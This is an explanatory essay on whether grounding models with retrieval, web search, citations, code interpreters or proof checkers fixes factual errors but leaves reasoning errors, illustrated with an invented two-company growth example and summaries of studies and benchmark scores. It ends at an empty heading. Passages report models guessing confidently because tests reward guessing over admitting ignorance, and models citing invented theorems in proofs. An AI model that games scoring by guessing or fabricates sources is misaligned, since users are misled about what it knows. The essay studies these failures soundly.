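# Whether grounding fixes factual errors in language models but leaves reasoning errors untouched

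## What grounding is and how each method works

Grounding means making a language model's answer depend on something outside the model's weights, such as retrieved documents, cited sources or the output of a tool. A language model is a program that takes some text, computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment (a token), and extends the text one token at a time. The weights are the billions of numbers it uses to compute those probabilities, and they stop changing when training ends. A model that answers from its weights alone is working closed-book. Chatbots that search the web and assistants that run code before they answer are grounded.

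Developers ground models mostly because models make errors when they answer without outside sources. A common view is that grounding fixes factual errors but not reasoning errors. A factual error comes from a false or missing premise about the world, while a reasoning error is a step that doesn't follow from the model's premises. How true this view is depends on what each method supplies and what the model must still do itself.

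One question can show the division of labour: "Which of these two companies grew faster last year, and by how much?" Call the companies Alder and Birch, both invented. Alder's revenue rose from $412 million to $478 million, and Birch's from $1,260 million to $1,424 million. Answering takes five steps:

1. Settle what "grew" and "last year" mean (revenue or profit, calendar year or financial year).
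2. Find four figures.
3. Check that the four figures measure the same thing over comparable periods.
4. Compute two growth rates and compare them.
5. Write the answer.

Alder grew by 16.0% and Birch by 13.0%, so the answer is Alder, by 3.0 percentage points. But Birch grew more in dollars ($164 million against $66 million), so the answer depends on step 1.

### How a model answers from its weights

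Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*, write the closed-book case as y = f_θ(x), where the answer y depends only on the question x and the weights θ. The training text shaped θ, but the model cannot consult that text when it answers.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are small by current standards, complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Both models are transformers, stacks of layers in which each token has a vector (a list of numbers). Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP updates each token's vector separately. Recall took three steps. First, early MLPs added many attributes of the company to the vector of the last token in "Beats Music".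 The relation, "is owned by", then passed to the last position in the sentence. Finally, attention at that position used the relation to extract the matching attribute from the "Beats Music" vector.

Researchers still disagree about where language models store facts. The older account treats the weight matrices as a lookup table that must grow in proportion to the number of facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative in which a subject's vector already contains the sum of its attributes, and the MLP is a general selector that picks out the one the question asks for. The paper proves that for N subjects with R attributes each, vectors of a length proportional to R log N are enough. For chains such as "the mother of the wife of x", a model that must answer in one pass needs either a lookup table covering every subject and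 relation or vectors that grow exponentially with the length of the chain, while a model that writes out the intermediate steps avoids both requirements. The proofs concern a toy setting, and the experiments on real pretrained models are preliminary. On either account, the weights contain no sentence that gives Alder's revenue and no record of the figure's source.

Language models do worst on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) links a model's ability to answer a question to the number of training documents relevant to that question. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, with most knowledge appearing infrequently.

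That explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it produces a wrong one instead of a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical argument. Take a test made half of valid statements and half of random errors, and use the model as a classifier, counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

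where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small after the first stage of training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for a person whose birthday is absent from the training data the classifier can only guess. Each right date also has 364 wrong ones, which makes |V|/|E| small. The bound therefore bites. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from that first stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing pays.

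The exact revenue of a mid-sized company, like a person's birthday, is close to arbitrary and probably appears in only a handful of documents. Last year's figure may also be newer than all of the training text.

Some closed-book errors occur because the model fails to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these facts from those the model never stored. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model also answers questions about it in different phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fail when asked which band played its first gig there. In the strongest recent models, rare facts are often stored but not recalled. Letting the model reason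 at length before it answers recovers a good share of them, but it cannot recover facts missing from the training data, such as a figure that a company published after training ended.

Closed-book, then, all five steps fall to the model, and step 2 is the likeliest to fail.

### One-shot retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant text and places it in the model's input before the model answers. In the notation of Asai and colleagues, a retriever uses the question x to find relevant text z in an index of documents, and the model then computes the answer y = f_θ(x, z). Retrieval changes the model's input but not its weights. Early RAG systems trained the retriever and the model together. Developers now usually add retrieved text to the input of an already trained model, which works even when they have no access to its weights.

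Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into chunks, often fixed windows of text with some overlap. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, point out that such windows cut passages mid-thought. In a financial report, for example, a revenue table can land in one chunk and its heading, "year to 30 June, in thousands", in another. One remedy, late chunking, runs the whole document through an encoder before forming a vector for each chunk, so that every vector reflects the surrounding text.

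Next, a separate embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The same model embeds the question, and the retriever ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Keyword search is the older alternative. *A-RAG* (2026) scores a chunk by the number of times each keyword occurs in it multiplied by the keyword's length, because longer words tend to be more specific. Embeddings can match "turnover" to "revenue", which keyword search cannot, but keyword search is more reliable for names, identifiers and other rare strings. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

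A second model, the reranker, may then reorder the best candidates, and the program inserts the top few into the input along with the question.

For Alder and Birch, retrieval does most of step 2. The retriever selects a handful of passages only by how closely they resemble the question, so a question naming both companies might bring back five passages about Alder and none about Birch. As Tang and colleagues note, a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad first query, and the model has no way to request more evidence. Even with all four figures in its input, the model must pick them out from the numbers around them, notice if Birch's financial year ends in June, and do the arithmetic. It also has to use the passages, since adding them to the input does not stop it from drawing on what its weights store about the two companies.

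### Repeated search by an agent

In this setting, an agent is a model that can act, observe the result and act again. Tang and colleagues distinguish agentic RAG from ordinary RAG by who controls the search. The designer of an ordinary pipeline fixes the sequence of steps in advance, including any loops, whereas an agentic model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. *ITER* (2026) traces this pattern to systems such as WebGPT and ReAct, which made search one of several actions a model could take to solve a problem.

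The model searches the web through the code around it, called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the harness builds the model's input, calls the tools and keeps the loop going. The model writes a search request as text, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the input, and the model continues from there.

Commercial systems work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for search in the company's Claude models, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison of several entities can take ten or more. In one sample prompt, similar to the Alder and Birch question, the user asks for the current share prices of Apple and Alphabet and then which has the better price-earnings ratio. In newer versions of the tool, the model can also write code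 that filters the search results before they enter its input. This saves space, but presumably a badly written filter can remove the passage the model needs.

In the two-company example, an agent can find Alder's annual report, discover that Birch's financial year ends in June, and search again for quarterly figures that cover the same period as Alder's. It therefore does step 2 more thoroughly than one-shot retrieval and has a real chance of completing step 3. Deep research systems repeat this loop over many more steps, then write a cited report.

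This method requires the model to make several new decisions. The first is whether to search at all. Anthropic states that Claude answers directly when a request draws on "stable knowledge" such as established facts, and searches when the information is current or changing. A model that mistakes changing information for stable knowledge will answer from memory even though it could have searched. If it does search, it must also decide how to word each query, which results to trust and when to stop. An agent that stops after finding three of the four figures lacks the fourth, just as it would if a retrieval system had failed to return it.

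### Citation of sources

A citation attaches a pointer to a claim so that a reader can check it. In Anthropic's scheme for developers, software splits plain-text documents into sentences, and the model answers in blocks, each of which can contain a claim and a list of the passages cited for it. The software extracts the quoted words from the document instead of having the model write them, so Anthropic's *Citations* can guarantee that every pointer is valid, meaning that it leads to a real place in a document the user supplied.

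A valid pointer does not guarantee citation support, which requires the cited source to contain what the citing sentence claims. For example, a sentence in a sample response from the web search documentation gives Claude Shannon's date of birth and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan. The quoted snippet, which the tool limits to 150 characters, includes the date but ends before any town is mentioned. The full page may well name Petoskey, but a reader would have to open it to check.

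Citation on its own lets the reader check step 2, but it gives the model no new information and takes over none of the five steps. In the running example, the model can cite an annual report for each of the four revenue figures, but not for the sentence "Alder grew faster, by 3.0 percentage points", because neither company published that comparison and the model inferred it from the cited figures.

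Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards. A citation found this way can still help a reader, but the answer is not grounded by the definition above, because it did not depend on the source.

### Code interpreters

A code interpreter runs code that the model writes and returns the output, so the model plans the solution and leaves the computation to the interpreter. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as a series of turns. Given a problem x, the model writes reasoning y₀ and code c₀. The interpreter runs c₀ and returns an output o₀. The model then writes its next turn with x, y₀, c₀ and o₀ in its context, and the exchange continues until the model gives a final answer.

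For Alder and Birch the program can be one line:

(478 − 412) / 412 − (1424 − 1260) / 1260

The interpreter returns 0.0300, or 3.0 percentage points, every time. It does the arithmetic in step 4, but the model still chooses the formula. If the model divides by the later year's revenue, the program runs and gives the wrong growth for Alder, 13.8%. Unlike a crash, this mistake produces no error message that the model could use to repair its code.

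Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with no internet access, so a program running inside it cannot look up Birch's revenue. The model must supply the figures from its weights, a document in its input or an uploaded file. According to the same documentation, Claude runs code for calculations with large numbers or many steps and does simple arithmetic directly, so it might not use the interpreter for a sum this small.

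### Proof checkers

A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The best-known is Lean, which is also a programming language. A person or model must first formalize the claim by rewriting the statement and its proof as code. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a term of that type, roughly as 7 is a term of the type "whole number". Lean checks a proof by confirming that the term has that type.

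A small program called the kernel checks each proof. The reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, lecture notes from MIT (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted search, so a model can propose proofs by any method, however unreliable, and the kernel will accept or reject each one. There are also independently written checkers in case the kernel has a bug.

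Lean can check a comparison of two growth rates, such as 66/412 > 164/1260. Cross-multiplying gives 83,160 > 67,568, and Lean's kernel accepts the proof. An interpreter could compute the same comparison, so Lean isn't needed here. A proof checker is more useful for long arguments, where a single bad step ruins the result, and for claims about infinitely many cases, which no program can try one by one.

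A checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk, and it can arise even in the toy example. When Lean divides one whole number by another, it drops the remainder, so 66/412 and 164/1260 both become 0. If the numbers were entered as whole numbers, the kernel would accept a valid proof that Alder and Birch grew at exactly the same rate, even though the formal statement would not be about growth. The kernel also has no access to the annual reports, so if the model had misread Birch's revenue, a proof using the wrong figure would still pass. A checker therefore takes over the verification in step 4, but the model must also translate the problem into formal language.

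### An order of tasks

The demands on the model change with the task, and it helps to put tasks in a rough order. With the two companies:

- Recall: what was Alder's revenue last year?
- Combining facts: which of the two companies has the older chief executive?
- Calculation and proof: by how many percentage points did their growth rates differ?
- Synthesis: what do thirty filings and analysts' reports, taken together, show about why Alder grew faster?
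- Judgment: will Alder still be growing faster in three years, and should a bank lend to it on that basis?

Retrieval research already has a shorter ordering. Tang and colleagues describe Adaptive-RAG, a system that sorts questions into those the model can answer directly, those that need one retrieval, and multi-hop questions, which need several facts joined in sequence. This ordering ranks questions by how much searching they need and does not extend to synthesis. The longer ordering is based on how much work remains after the evidence is found, from copying a figure to weighing considerations that no document settles.

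It is only a rough scale of difficulty, since a model can fail at a hard proof and still handle an easy judgment well. It is also a simplification, because most real tasks mix the types. The question about Alder and Birch, for example, requires recalling four figures, combining them and doing a calculation, along with a little judgment about what the person asking meant by "grew".

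## Telling factual errors from reasoning errors

The view that grounding fixes factual errors but not reasoning errors assumes someone can tell the two apart. Suppose a model reports that Alder's revenue grew by 20% last year, when the right figure is 16.0%. If it took Alder's latest revenue to be $494 million instead of $478 million and then divided correctly, it made a factual error. If it had both revenues right but divided incorrectly, it made a reasoning error. The wrong answer is the same either way, so a reader needs to see the working to know which error it was.

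Grounding adds two places where an answer can go wrong:

- In a search error, the needed evidence never reaches the model, as when a retriever returns nothing about Birch.
- In a reading error, the evidence reaches the model, but the model misreads or ignores it. It might copy Birch's revenue from the wrong column of the annual report, or answer from memory with the report in its input.

These four labels overlap. "Factual" and "reasoning" describe what is wrong with the argument behind an answer, while "search" and "reading" describe how a grounded system came to lack a premise. A search error becomes a factual error if the model fills the gap with a guess, but not if it reports that the premise is missing. Better retrieval reduces search errors but doesn't help when the model misreads the right page.

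### How to sort an error

One test is to write out the argument as premises and steps, check whether each premise is true, and then check whether each step's conclusion would follow if its premises were true.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of when retrieved text is enough to answer a question, gives a simple example. If a text states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, a model should not conclude that Bob was born there too. It can if the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

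Any reasoning error can be redescribed as a factual error by attributing an unstated false premise to the model. If the model silently assumed that people are born where their mothers were, then its step about Bob is valid and the mistake is the false assumption. This works for any invalid argument, because one can always add the premise "if all this is true, so is the conclusion". Sorting errors therefore requires a convention about which premises to attribute to the model. The natural one is to count only those that it wrote down or had in its input, which makes the mistake about Bob a reasoning error. This convention can't be applied when a model gives only its final answer, because the model hasn't shown its working.

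How strictly a conclusion must follow also depends on the subject. A mathematical proof allows no exceptions, but ordinary questions need a looser standard. For example, Joren and colleagues accept that Ali, who "lives in Paris", lives in France if the text also includes a train from Paris to Marseille, because nobody can take a train there from Paris, Texas.

### Four hard cases

A model can make a factual error in pure mathematics by misremembering a theorem. For example, its proof might rely on the claim that every bounded sequence converges. This is false, since the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … is bounded but does not converge. The model has probably half-remembered a true theorem, which covers only bounded sequences that never fall or never rise. If every step that uses the false claim is valid, the error is factual. The same claim would be the result of a reasoning error if the model had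 derived it through a faulty proof.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several models write and check proofs of open research problems. Without a separate citation check, strong models such as Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 wrote proofs in which a high percentage of the citations had some fault, such as an invented theorem or a source that did not contain the claimed result. A proof built on an invented lemma can look logically sound, but comparing the lemma with its supposed source exposes the fault. Checking citations can therefore rescue some proofs or at least catch bad ones.

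Other proofs fail even though their sources are fine. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) covers eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model that Google released in 2025, on three research questions. None reached a correct final answer. On two of the questions, the citation check confirmed all but one citation in ten, so most of the problems there had other causes. Eight proofs by an older model are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a proof with clean citations can still reach a wrong result.

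The next case is a true fact applied to the wrong person. Suppose two economists are named Maria Lind, one born in 1951 and the other in 1968, and a model says the younger was born in 1951. The birth year is wrong, so the answer contains a factual error, but that error can have different causes. If the model had a passage about each woman and mixed them up, it misread them. If it had only the passage about the older woman, the search failed and the model guessed. If it wrote "the names match, so this must be the same person", it drew a bad inference.

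Published classifications differ on how to label errors in applying a known fact. *ReasoningLens* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding faults in long chains of reasoning, groups the misuse of knowledge with wrong recall as "knowledge errors". *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) groups the wrong application of a fact with wrong arithmetic as "calculation errors". Rates of factual and reasoning errors from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

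A model can also reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In Advani's example, a model asked for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct only because two mistakes cancel. The model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. Advani tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of their right answers. Three other models scored each step, and reasoning with an average score below 0.8 counted as flawed. This standard was fairly strict, since one wrong step in four was enough to fail it.

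Much stronger models can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason when they judge proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 model-written proofs that experts had marked as valid or invalid. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1% when its reasons also had to agree with the experts' analysis. Ordinary accuracy scores understate reasoning errors because they count a right verdict with a wrong reason as a success.

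Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, get around this by having models write proofs in a simple formal notation that a program can check step by step. They found that models often write invalid steps that they reject when shown the same inference on its own. This suggests that how reliably a model reasons through a step depends on what surrounds it.

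The last hard case is a false conclusion that looks like a factual error. "Birch grew faster than Alder" looks like something the model read, but it could equally be the result of a calculation the model did not show. Joren and colleagues examined models' wrong answers when the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question. Some came from a failure to combine the facts, and in others the source disagreed with the answer key. In a substantial number of cases, the cause was hard to determine.

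Automated judges are unreliable at this too. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant errors of known types in otherwise clean reasoning traces, and people then checked the 130 examples. Of the five models tested on finding the errors, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best, catching 97% of the safety problems, 67% of the knowledge errors and 48% of the logical errors. Automated counts of reasoning errors are therefore likely to be too low.

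### Two categories or a continuum

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes the clearest distinction between factual and reasoning errors. The survey divides hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong output, into two classes. Knowledge-based hallucinations lack factual support, conflict with real-world knowledge or fail to use relevant information properly. Logic-based hallucinations come from invalid inference, inconsistent chains of reasoning or conclusions that don't suit the context. The survey pairs the first class with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the second with step-by-step reasoning, tools and symbolic logic.

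That pairing resembles the common view but doesn't go as far. Li and colleagues describe the split as a way to organize the field, not a complete account of causes, and they add "composite" hallucinations, which combine missing knowledge and bad reasoning. Their first class also includes reading errors, which more documents may not fix. They also list calculators and code interpreters, which are forms of grounding, as remedies for bad logic. The survey therefore supports at most a claim about retrieved documents, not about grounding in general.

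Asai and colleagues were more hopeful earlier, in 2024. They wrote that retrieval reduced factual errors, but that outside knowledge-heavy tasks such as question answering, models with retrieval struggled to use helpful text. They blamed retrieval methods that mostly looked for text resembling the question, and the shallow interaction between retriever and model. They expected better designs to extend the benefit to other tasks.

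*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) treats knowledge and reasoning as the two ends of a continuum and places tasks along it by how much intermediate transformation they need. Recalling a capital city needs almost none, while comparing, calculating or keeping track of a changing situation needs a lot. Most tasks need both recall and transformation.

To look for traces of this inside models, they trained a simple classifier to identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question from a model's internal state before it answered. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat a baseline of always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ (science questions), 22 on BioMixQA (biomedicine), 18 on LogiQA (logic) and 11 on MathQA (mathematics). This looks more like a gradual decline than a sharp divide between factual and reasoning questions. Two other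 small models showed a sharper divide, with results near the baseline on logic and mathematics. These are correlations, and differences in how people wrote the questions and answer options may explain part of them.

A third approach scores knowledge and reasoning separately for the same answer. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) breaks a model's working into steps and calculates two numbers. The knowledge index is the share of steps whose factual content agrees with a reference source. Information gain measures progress towards the right answer:

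information gain = average over steps of (perplexity before the step − perplexity after it)

Perplexity here is low when a separate model gives the right answer a high probability. A step can score well on one measure and badly on the other, because a false claim may still point towards the right answer and a true one may be irrelevant.

However, information gain does not measure whether reasoning is valid. The differences add up to the first perplexity minus the last, so the score is the total drop divided by the number of steps. A model that takes twice as many steps to reach the same confidence gets half the score. In one of the paper's main results, training 7-billion-parameter models on worked medical answers raised the average knowledge index from 49.7 to 63.4 and cut information gain from 0.39 to 0.22. Some of that decrease may reflect longer answers instead of worse inferences.

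The same paper has an example in which every stated fact is correct but the answer is wrong. A model recommends the eye drug fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. The model could have lacked information about ketotifen's side effects, or it could have had that information and made a reasoning error by failing to compare the two drugs. Testing it separately on ketotifen would help determine which happened.

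Wang and colleagues' continuum of tasks is compatible with Li and colleagues' two-way split of failures. A task can require any mixture of recall and inference, and a particular failure on it can still be clearly a factual error, such as a wrong date, or a reasoning error, such as a bad deduction.

### The argument for the common view

The argument has three parts:

1. Grounding supplies facts that the model lacks.
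2. It supplies only premises, never inferences.
3. So errors of inference stay as frequent as before.

A stronger version adds that grounding creates new errors.

The objection to (1) is that grounding supplies a fact only if the search finds it, the source is right and the model reads it correctly. Any of these conditions can fail, so even the claim that grounding fixes factual errors needs testing.

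Against (2), tools and documents can both contain inferences that someone or something has already made. A code interpreter does the division itself, and an analyst's note that Alder outgrew Birch by 3.0 points saves the model from comparing the growth rates. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reject the view that a conclusion adds nothing to the premises it follows from, which would imply that a model with all the premises already has the conclusion in some sense. Fermat's last theorem may follow from the axioms of mathematics, but nobody knew that it was true until Andrew Wiles proved it. Anyone who looks the theorem up can now use it as a premise without having to prove it.

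The step to (3) depends on a further premise, that a model reasons equally well whatever is in its input, and the argument gives no reason to believe this. Even if grounding supplied only premises, changing the input could make the model's inferences better or worse. The model might combine facts more reliably when it doesn't also have to recall them, or a useful passage might show how to set the problem up. Pages of irrelevant text might make its inferences worse.

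Grounding creates new kinds of error, since a model that answers from memory alone cannot make a search error. That doesn't mean grounding creates more errors overall. When a search misses a fact, the model might have got that fact wrong from memory anyway.

### Why the remaining errors mislead

Suppose that a question needs three facts and three inferences. The model gets each fact right with probability r and each inference right with probability s, all independently, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. Then

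accuracy = r³ × s³

and the share of questions that fail through inference alone is r³ × (1 − s³), since all three facts must be right and at least one inference wrong.

Suppose r = 0.7 and s = 0.9 when the model answers closed-book. Accuracy is then 0.343 × 0.729, or 25%, and 9% of questions fail through inference alone. If retrieval raises r to 0.98 and leaves s unchanged, accuracy rises to 69%, and the share of questions that fail through inference alone rises to 26%. The table adds two variations, one where distractors (documents on the right topic that don't help) lower s to 0.85 and one where grounding raises s to 0.93.

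| | Closed-book | Grounded, same reasoning | Grounded, worse reasoning | Grounded, better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r (each fact) | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| s (each inference) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Right answers | 25% | 69% | 58% | 76% |
| Fail through facts alone | 48% | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Fail through inference alone | 9% | 26% | 36% | 18% |
| Fail through both | 18% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
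| Inference-only failures, as a share of all failures | 12% | 81% | 86% | 76% |
| Questions with any bad inference | 27% | 27% | 39% | 20% |

With s fixed at 0.9, pure reasoning failures rise from 12% to 81% of all failures. The share rises steeply in all three grounded columns, including the one where reasoning improved, so a high share doesn't show that grounding damaged reasoning or failed to help it. A rise in the raw count doesn't show this either. In the column where reasoning improved, failures through inference alone double from 9% to 18% of questions, because some questions that used to fail on both facts and inference now fail only on inference.

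The bottom row does track reasoning, but it is hard to observe because someone must check every inference in every answer, including the correct answers and those that already contain a factual error. Many error counts stop at the first mistake. Kong and colleagues had their experts annotate whole proofs because the first mistake in a proof is often trivial and the one that invalidates the proof comes later.

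An error type can make up a larger share of flawed steps without becoming more frequent. In Advani's study, when the small models received reference text along with the question, calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 52.7% of flawed steps, while logical leaps rose from 14.3% to 17.6%. This doesn't establish Advani's conclusion that logical leaps increased, because the same number of leaps would make up 17.6% of flawed steps if the total fell by 19%. Such a fall is plausible, since Advani also found that the reference text improved the average quality of the steps.

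The example is simplified, since real errors are not independent and a model with a wrong fact sometimes still reaches the right answer. Accounting for this would change the numbers, but the share of remaining errors would still be an unreliable guide.

### Experiments that can separate the two

The most direct design supplies gold evidence, meaning the exact facts the question needs. This sets r to 1, so accuracy in the example is s³, or 73%. To test whether extra text harms reasoning, the experimenter gives the same facts again, surrounded by distractors. If s falls to 0.85, accuracy drops to 61%, and missing facts cannot be the reason. The drop could still include reading errors, because the model must find the facts among the distractors. Giving the facts first as a bare list and then inside their original passages helps measure reading errors separately. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning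 Sandbox* (2026) uses this kind of design, with four versions of the input for each question.

In another design, researchers ask a model the same questions with and without documents. This comparison alone measures the total effect of grounding, which can hide a loss in reasoning. In the example, accuracy rises from 25% to 58% even though s has fallen. Researchers can address this by keeping only questions for which the model already knows every fact, which they can check by asking for each fact separately. Documents then have no missing facts to supply, so a change in accuracy comes mainly from how the model uses the facts it has. However, these questions tend to be about well-known things, and the result may not carry over to obscure ones.

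Researchers can also score only the cases in which retrieval succeeded. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Separating sufficient from insufficient cases splits accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = P(evidence sufficient) × accuracy given sufficient evidence + P(evidence insufficient) × accuracy given insufficient evidence

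If a retriever finds sufficient evidence for 60% of questions, and the model answers 80% of those correctly and 40% of the rest, accuracy is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 64%. A retriever that finds sufficient evidence for 90% of questions should raise accuracy to 76% if nothing else changes. If accuracy reaches only 70%, and the 40% figure has held, then the model now correctly answers only 73% of the questions with sufficient evidence, down from 80%, so something after retrieval got worse.

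Even with insufficient evidence, the strongest models that Joren and colleagues tested, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave correct answers in 35–62% of cases. Mostly, they seem to have learned the answer in training. Some questions were also easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members, and sometimes the text contained part of the missing information and the model had learned the rest.

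Accuracy given sufficient evidence also doesn't measure reasoning alone, because a model can answer wrongly by misreading the context or by relying on a false source. False sources affect the measure because Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient even if the answer it supports is wrong. This lets them label contexts without an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the labelling and agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.

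Measuring accuracy only where retrieval succeeds also creates a selection problem. Suppose a model with sufficient evidence correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. A weak retriever finds evidence only for easy questions, so the model scores 90% on them. A stronger retriever finds evidence for equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and the score falls to 75%, although the model does no worse on any question. A fair comparison of the two retrievers uses only the questions for which both found sufficient evidence.

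## Looking up single facts

The argument for the common view assumes that grounding supplies facts the model lacks. Short factual questions fit this assumption best, because the model has to infer almost nothing once the right sentence is in its input. If search did little to improve answers to these questions, the common view would be wrong about facts, regardless of how search affects reasoning.

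### Scores with and without search

The cleanest way to measure how grounding affects factual recall is to ask one model the same questions twice, first without search and then with it. SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short-answer questions, is a common test. Its questions were chosen with GPT-4's failures in mind, so scores without search are probably lower than they would be on everyday questions.

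In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), the reasoning model o3 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly without browsing and 51% wrongly, so it almost never declined to answer. Three months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported that o3 with browsing answered 95.4% correctly and 4.6% wrongly. A leaderboard page, Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, lists o3's score without browsing as 54%, so the gain from browsing is 41 to 46 percentage points, depending on the source. With either starting score, browsing removed about nine in ten of the wrong answers.

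When scores are this close to 100%, flaws in the answer key start to matter. ChatGPT agent, a later system that researches more thoroughly, scored only 91.4%. OpenAI checked by hand and found cases where the extra research had exposed possible flaws in the grading, such as where Wikipedia may be wrong. A browsing model might also find a published copy of the test, which would inflate its score.

Newer results avoid that last problem. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed since February 2026, which is later than any training cutoff reported by their models' developers. These facts include footballers' transfers, company revenues and revised drug labels. The models had to judge whether a claim containing either the current or the outdated value was accurate. The table shows some of these results alongside o3's, including o3's scores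 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. For the changed facts, the percentages exclude abstentions.

| Model | Questions | Closed-book | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | SimpleQA | 49% | 95.4% | 46 |
| o3 | PersonQA | 59% | 96.6% | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's own search | Changed facts | 55.7% | 97.5% | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Changed facts | 51.0% | 93.1% | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Changed facts | 53.6% | 93.8% | 40 |
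| qwen3-8b | Changed facts | 58.4% | 85.4% | 27 |

Closed-book scores near 50% are about what coin flips would achieve on claims like these. On open questions, where a coin flip doesn't help, Luna got 24 of its 103 closed-book attempts right and 188 of 201 with search. Caution is needed with the last three rows because those models searched a fixed list of ten results per fact, and the researchers made sure the list always included a page with the right answer. Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had no such help in the run shown here.

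The 40-point gain does not apply to every question. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), models answered 98.5–99.5% of one group of questions correctly without searching because they had already learned the answers in training, so search could add at most 1.5 points. Search helps most with rare and recent facts. The scores also cover only single questions with short answers, not the multi-turn conversations that *HalluHard* (2026) tests.

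### The FACTS scores

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google published *The FACTS Leaderboard*, which tested 15 models on answering questions from memory and with search. Gemini 3 Pro led with 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% and 73.2%. The gap between a model's two scores is not a reliable measure of how much search helps, because the two tests use different questions, and the researchers filtered them in different ways.

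The memory test uses questions that many people ask. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them with search, and a question was kept only if a Wikipedia page backed the answer and five open-weight models all failed it closed-book. Human annotators then checked the remaining questions. One example is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

Most questions in the search test need several facts. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (*Grave of the Vampire*). The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. From one of the four subsets, they also removed the questions it could answer with search.

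The 0.7-point difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores from memory (63.2%) and with search (63.9%) probably understates how much search helps. The memory questions came from a pool that the same model had already answered using search, with Wikipedia supporting the answers. With search, it would presumably get nearly all of them right.

### Searches that miss

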